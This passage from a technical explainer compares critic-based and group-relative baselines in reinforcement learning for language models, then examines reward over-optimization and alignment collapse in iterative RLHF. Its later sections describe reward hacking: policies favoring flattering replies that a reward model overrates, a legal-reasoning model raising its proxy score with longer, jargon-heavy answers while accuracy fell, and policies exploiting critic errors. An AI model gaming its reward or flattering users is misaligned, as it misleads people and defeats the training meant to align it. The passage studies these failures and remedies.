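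The scores are training rewards averaged over two or three runs, not results on held-out problems. The runs with critics also used more hardware. For Sudoku, they used six machines with eight GPUs each, while the group-mean run used four. In their test on 1,460 mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning, but performance on new problems peaked sooner and then declined.

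### Mixing the two baselines

A developer doesn't have to choose one baseline for the whole run. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which combines the siblings' average with the critic's prediction:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t).$$

Training starts at $\rho = 0$, which is RLOO. After each batch, the algorithm finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the batch's rewards with the smallest squared error, and moves the current value a twentieth of the way toward it. The new value takes effect in the next batch, because fitting a baseline to a batch's own rewards would bias that batch's update.

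Mixing the critic's estimate with the siblings' average helps when the two make different errors. Suppose the policy succeeds half the time and each group has four responses. The average of a response's three siblings is then typically off by 0.29. Suppose the critic is typically off by 0.22, roughly the error that Shan and colleagues found for a frozen policy. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the critic is 0.63, and the mixture is typically off by 0.17. EVPO switches between the critic and the batch average instead of mixing them, so its baseline can't be more accurate than the better of the two.

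TETHER beat the ordinary critic in all four tasks where Venkatraman and colleagues tested it, including formal proofs in the Lean language. It beat the group mean in two, matched it in the program task and did slightly worse in Sudoku. The ordinary critic also did worst in Sudoku, even though $\rho$ settled at its highest value there, meaning that the critic eventually predicted rewards well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the ordinary critic harmed the policy early, before the critic had learned much, and that the policy never recovered. Their critics had only 20 updates before policy training began.

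### Was the critic useless or badly trained?

The Sudoku result suggests that PPO can lose because of a poor start even if its critic later becomes useful. The comparisons from earlier sections, which all used mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, suggest the same. The first two rows give AIME scores, and the others give averages over different sets of tests.

| Study | Model | GRPO | PPO | Study's own critic method | Who reported the GRPO score |
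|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.9 | Same study |
| *VAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 (DAPO) | 5 | 60 | Earlier DAPO report |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 | Same study |
| *TPPO* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 | Same study |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 | Same study |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 51.6 | Same study |

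Unequal tuning is most likely to affect the fifth column, because researchers have a reason to work hardest on their own method. The GRPO and PPO columns are safer to compare, since both are baselines. In the first two rows, PPO had a badly initialized critic and a critic lambda below 1, and it failed completely. In the last four, the difference between GRPO and PPO is never more than a point and averages close to zero.

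PPO's early losses to group-relative methods on long responses are therefore weak evidence about critics in general. But if critics reliably assigned credit to single steps, PPO should have clearly outperformed group-relative methods once those faults were fixed, and it only matched them.

Some faults remain in standard software, such as the unbounded output that lets a critic predict impossible values. Qi and colleagues fixed this by passing the output $z_\phi$ through a bounded function:

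$$V_\phi(s) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z_\phi(s)\right).$$

They also found that explained variance can be high even when the training target is bad. With a critic lambda of 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy remained unstable, because the target was built largely from the critic's own earlier predictions.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation used sixteen responses per prompt, and PPO-style training used one, with the same total number of responses and the same rule for limiting policy updates. Their critic recipe achieved higher training reward and AIME 2025 accuracy than the group method. It also beat a critic that already had an accurate training target and a length-dependent $\lambda$. The recipe added only a bounded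 output and unnormalized advantages to that critic, neither of which needs a larger network or more data.

### Agents and current practice

The case for critics is strongest in long tasks with tools, where each attempt takes a lot of compute. In the terminal experiments by Wei and colleagues, generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, not counting the computers that ran the agent's commands. With a critic, the policy can learn from a single attempt per task as soon as that attempt ends.

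Hou and colleagues built their asynchronous method, SAO, around this advantage. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on verifiable rewards with 128 responses per update, either one for each of 128 prompts with a critic or eight for each of 16 prompts with GRPO.

| Method | Average of four mathematics tests, with Python | SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.7% | not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's policy-update rule | 79.6% | 27.0% |
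| SAO | 83.6% | 29.8% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Adding SAO's update rule, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it, prevented the collapse. Most of the gap between standard GRPO and SAO therefore came from the policy update rather than from SAO's critic. SAO and the corrected GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps, then diverged. The resulting lead, at 128 responses per update, is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found at that batch size, so it might shrink with larger batches.

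Most studies don't test critic speed, but one of SAO's ablations comes close. When the critic took one update per batch instead of two, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on the harder BeyondAIME. The critic's explained variance was also lower after about 400 steps. Hou and colleagues conclude that one update is too few to track the policy. But a second update would help the critic learn even if the policy were fixed, so the result doesn't show that lag caused the drop.

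Pretraining the critic also affects how well it compares with group-relative methods. SAO began with a critic pretrained on a large amount of data, which its developers have not released. *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without it, and GRPO then did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic version still did better on multi-turn agent tasks. The critic version was far behind early in training, so *Li2SAO* starts with group-relative advantages and switches to the critic once the critic has learned enough.

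Group methods can also assign credit more finely in multi-turn tasks. *ProAct* (2026) compares several actions taken from the same point in a task, rather than whole attempts, and adds Monte Carlo estimates of each action's value. This works where software can restore an earlier state, which many real environments don't allow.

Published recipes for large models now include training both with and without a critic. Most open-source projects followed DeepSeek-R1 in using GRPO, but Z.AI used SAO for the agent-task part of training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Tencent's terminal agent and ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 agent also learned with critics.

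## What if the reward itself is wrong or changes during training?

In RLHF, a critic can predict the reward model's scores perfectly even when those scores don't match what people want. Suppose a policy gives a careful reply half the time and a flattering one the other half. People would rate the careful reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.4. The reward model scores the careful reply correctly but gives the flattering one 0.8. Before the reply is generated, a perfect critic predicts the average score, 0.7, so the flattering reply has an advantage of +0.1 and the careful one has an advantage of −0.1. If the rewards were people's ratings, the signs would be reversed.

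Comparing the critic with Monte Carlo values would not reveal this problem, because the same reward model scores the sampled continuations. Removing the critic, as RLOO does, would not help either, because RLOO's baseline comes from the same scores and its average update still favors the flattering reply.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split the reward model's score into the true utility $U$ of a response and an error $\varepsilon$. The policy gradient then splits the same way:

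$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[U] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon].$$

They call the second part the hacking gradient. An accurate critic reduces the noise in the sum, so the policy needs fewer responses to learn both what people like and what the reward model overrates. On math problems with verifiable rewards, Shan and colleagues found that PPO with a pretrained critic learned faster than GRPO and RLOO early in training. If a good critic brings the same speed-up with a learned reward model, the policy should also start exploiting that model's errors sooner, but they did not test this.

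### Reward over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after response quality has begun to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer matches what people want.

Not every error in the reward has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks responses correctly. The harm comes from errors that favor responses the policy can learn to produce. Even with these errors, according to the paper, quality can rise and then fall, fall from the start, or keep improving.

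Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed the rise and fall in a simulation where a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people and labeled the training data for a much smaller reward model. A 410-million-parameter policy then learned from the small model's scores with PPO. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), its gold score dropped sharply and became negative. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because, at their coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 from the reward.

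The same problem appears without a critic. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

Rejection sampling uses no critic or policy gradient. It generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can still pick responses that the reward model overrates. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, reduced this problem by training the reward model to give lower scores to the responses that rejection sampling selected, while still fitting the human preference data. On a summarization task, the selected responses beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the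 time, up from 32.0%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports over-optimization in DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs.

### Can the policy exploit the critic?

Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates resist reward hacking because they serve as a baseline and leave the expected objective unchanged. They contrast these estimates with process reward models, which score each step of a response and add those scores to the reward, so a policy can raise its total reward by writing steps that the model overrates.

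The argument holds for their experiments, apart from the effects of clipping and normalization, because they set $\lambda$ to 1. But it applies only to the critic's mistakes. A baseline doesn't change the objective, so it can't correct for a faulty reward model.

With an actor lambda below 1, the argument no longer holds. The critic's later predictions enter the advantage, so training reinforces reaching prefixes that the critic overrates. Unlike a frozen reward model, a critic that keeps learning can correct itself. As the policy reaches an overrated prefix more often, the critic trains on more of the lower-than-predicted rewards that follow. If it closes 10% of the gap per update, an error of 0.3 halves in about seven updates. The error lasts longer if the network can't distinguish the overrated prefix from better ones, and it never goes away if the value model is frozen, as in DVPO.

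Policies in continuous control are well known to exploit their critics. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studies algorithms that adjust a policy's actions in the direction the critic predicts will help. The policy tends to find actions whose values the critic overestimates, even if the critic's errors average to zero. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 0.65 on average. The critic then trains on its own prediction for the chosen action, which passes the overestimate back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues reduced the problem by training two critics and using the lower prediction in the training target.

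PPO for language models is less exposed to this because it adjusts the probabilities of tokens the policy has sampled, rather than searching for the action with the highest predicted value. If the critic lambda is 1, the critic's overestimates also don't enter its own training targets.

The closest evidence from language models is indirect and comes from training with verifiable rewards. In the unstable runs by Qi and colleagues with $\lambda$ at 0.99, keeping the critic's predictions between 0 and 1 was enough to let the training reward approach 1. This shows that bad predictions can disrupt the policy through bootstrapping, but not that the policy shifted toward prefixes the critic overrated. The collapse in response length that Yuan and colleagues reported looks more like exploitation, but with the critic's error reversed. Their policy appears to have shifted away from long reasoning because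 the critic underrated unfinished text.

In simulated control, the harm increased with the amount of bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with three versions of PPO on HalfCheetah episodes of 25 actions. GRPO overtook the version that bootstrapped most once batches reached about 4,000 episodes. It caught up with the middle version at about 16,000 episodes, but never with the one that bootstrapped least. These results are consistent with a bias that larger batches can't remove, though they don't show which states the critic overrated.

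A direct test in a language model would compare the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values at many prefixes, then check whether the policy later favors the prefixes the critic overestimated more than their true values justify.

### When the target moves at a fixed prefix

The reward in RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so the value of a prefix is the expected score minus the expected penalties still to come. If the expected divergence over the rest of a response grows from 5 to 15 nats, a penalty coefficient of 0.02 lowers the value by 0.2, even if the expected score stays the same. Some developers replace the reference model with the current policy between rounds of training. This resets the divergence to zero, which in this example raises the value the critic should predict by 0.3.

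Changing the coefficient can make an exact critic wrong even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the policy must choose between token E, which leads to a higher score, and token F, which keeps it closer to the reference model. The table leaves out the penalty for the choice itself.

| Token | Expected score | Divergence still to come | Value at coefficient 0.01 | Value at coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
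| E | 1.0 | 10 nats | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.9 | 2 nats | 0.88 | 0.86 |

When a developer doubles the penalty coefficient to keep the policy closer to the reference, F becomes the better choice by 0.06, but a critic that was exact before the change still rates E higher by 0.02. With an actor lambda of 0, the policy therefore keeps moving toward E until the critic adapts. With a lambda of 0.95, a penalty 14 tokens ahead counts about half at the new rate and half at the old one, while a penalty 100 tokens ahead counts almost entirely at the old rate. With a lambda of 1, the average update is correct immediately, and the outdated critic only adds noise.

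If the critic closes 1% of the gap per update, half the error remains after about 69 updates. A controller that keeps adjusting the coefficient would keep changing the critic's target. The critic could instead predict the expected score and the expected divergence separately, and the algorithm could combine them using the current coefficient. The critic would then have nothing to relearn when only the coefficient changed.

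Rescaling rewards causes a similar mismatch. If a developer doubles all rewards, prefixes worth 0.3 and 0.4 become worth 0.6 and 0.8. The old critic still ranks them correctly but underestimates the difference by half. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes all the old critic's estimates 1 too low. With an actor lambda below 1, the policy then favors short responses until the critic adapts. Developers can avoid both errors by applying the same change to the critic's final linear layer.

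Retraining the reward model can shift the rewards by accident. Reward models usually learn from the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all scores leaves the training loss unchanged. A new reward model can therefore rank responses much like the old one but give a different average score. It may also have learned new preferences, which a simple adjustment to the critic can't correct for. A critic kept from the previous round then needs further training, even if the policy hasn't changed.

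### Collapse in iterative RLHF

Many developers retrain the reward model on responses from the latest policy, hoping to correct errors the policy has learned to exploit. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can fail because the policy now influences the reward model's training data, but standard algorithms treat the reward model as fixed during each policy update.

They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by choosing which responses to produce, and the reward model follows by fitting the feedback on them. As in two-timescale theory, the follower trains almost to convergence before the leader moves again. The full gradient of the policy's objective then corresponds to an effective reward

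$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \left\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\right\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. The vector $\mathcal I(x,y)$ describes how they would change if response $y$ had slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average score. The added term therefore measures how producing a response today affects the scores the policy will earn after retraining. PPO leaves it out. Even a perfect critic can't supply it, because the critic predicts the current reward model's score.

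Without this term, the policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those errors, but by then the policy may have moved to another region where the reward model has little data. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward:

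$$-\gamma\,\left(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\right)\left\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, which lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. This version requires the true utility $U$, which developers don't have in practice. If $\gamma$ times the squared gradient equals 1, the corrected reward is exactly $U$, so this version succeeds in simulations partly because it has access to $U$. A second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update.

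The full theory doesn't guarantee better behavior either. The leader still maximizes the reward model's score, so it might also gain by producing data that make the reward model's scores too high. The approximation avoids this by including only a response's effect on its own score.

In a simulation with a known utility function, the standard method approached the best policy and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true utility reached the best policy. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Simpler changes also worked. With 256 units per layer, the standard method largely avoided collapse, and with all past data it came close to the best policy. Keeping 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help.

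The language-model experiment is weaker evidence of collapse. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the reward model selected one of eight responses for the policy to imitate, so there was no critic. A frozen copy of the starting model stood in for people and favored text to which it assigned high probability. Another language model compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions that test truthfulness.

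| FPO version compared with the standard method | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the simulated preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| With the estimated error | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The second row is the fairer test because that version had no extra information when selecting responses. Its lead is small and comes from one training run. Win rates also can't show whether the standard policy improved and then collapsed, as it did in the simulation.

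Wolf and colleagues found that retraining helped in their simulation, which used PPO and four rounds of new preferences. The gap between the small reward model and the gold one shrank, and the policy's gold score improved, though most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. Gauthier and colleagues also found in their simulation that keeping past data helped. Every method still showed some over-optimization after the fourth round of Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

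The best results came from restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its choices had become much less random, so even with a better reward model, training had few good alternatives to reinforce.
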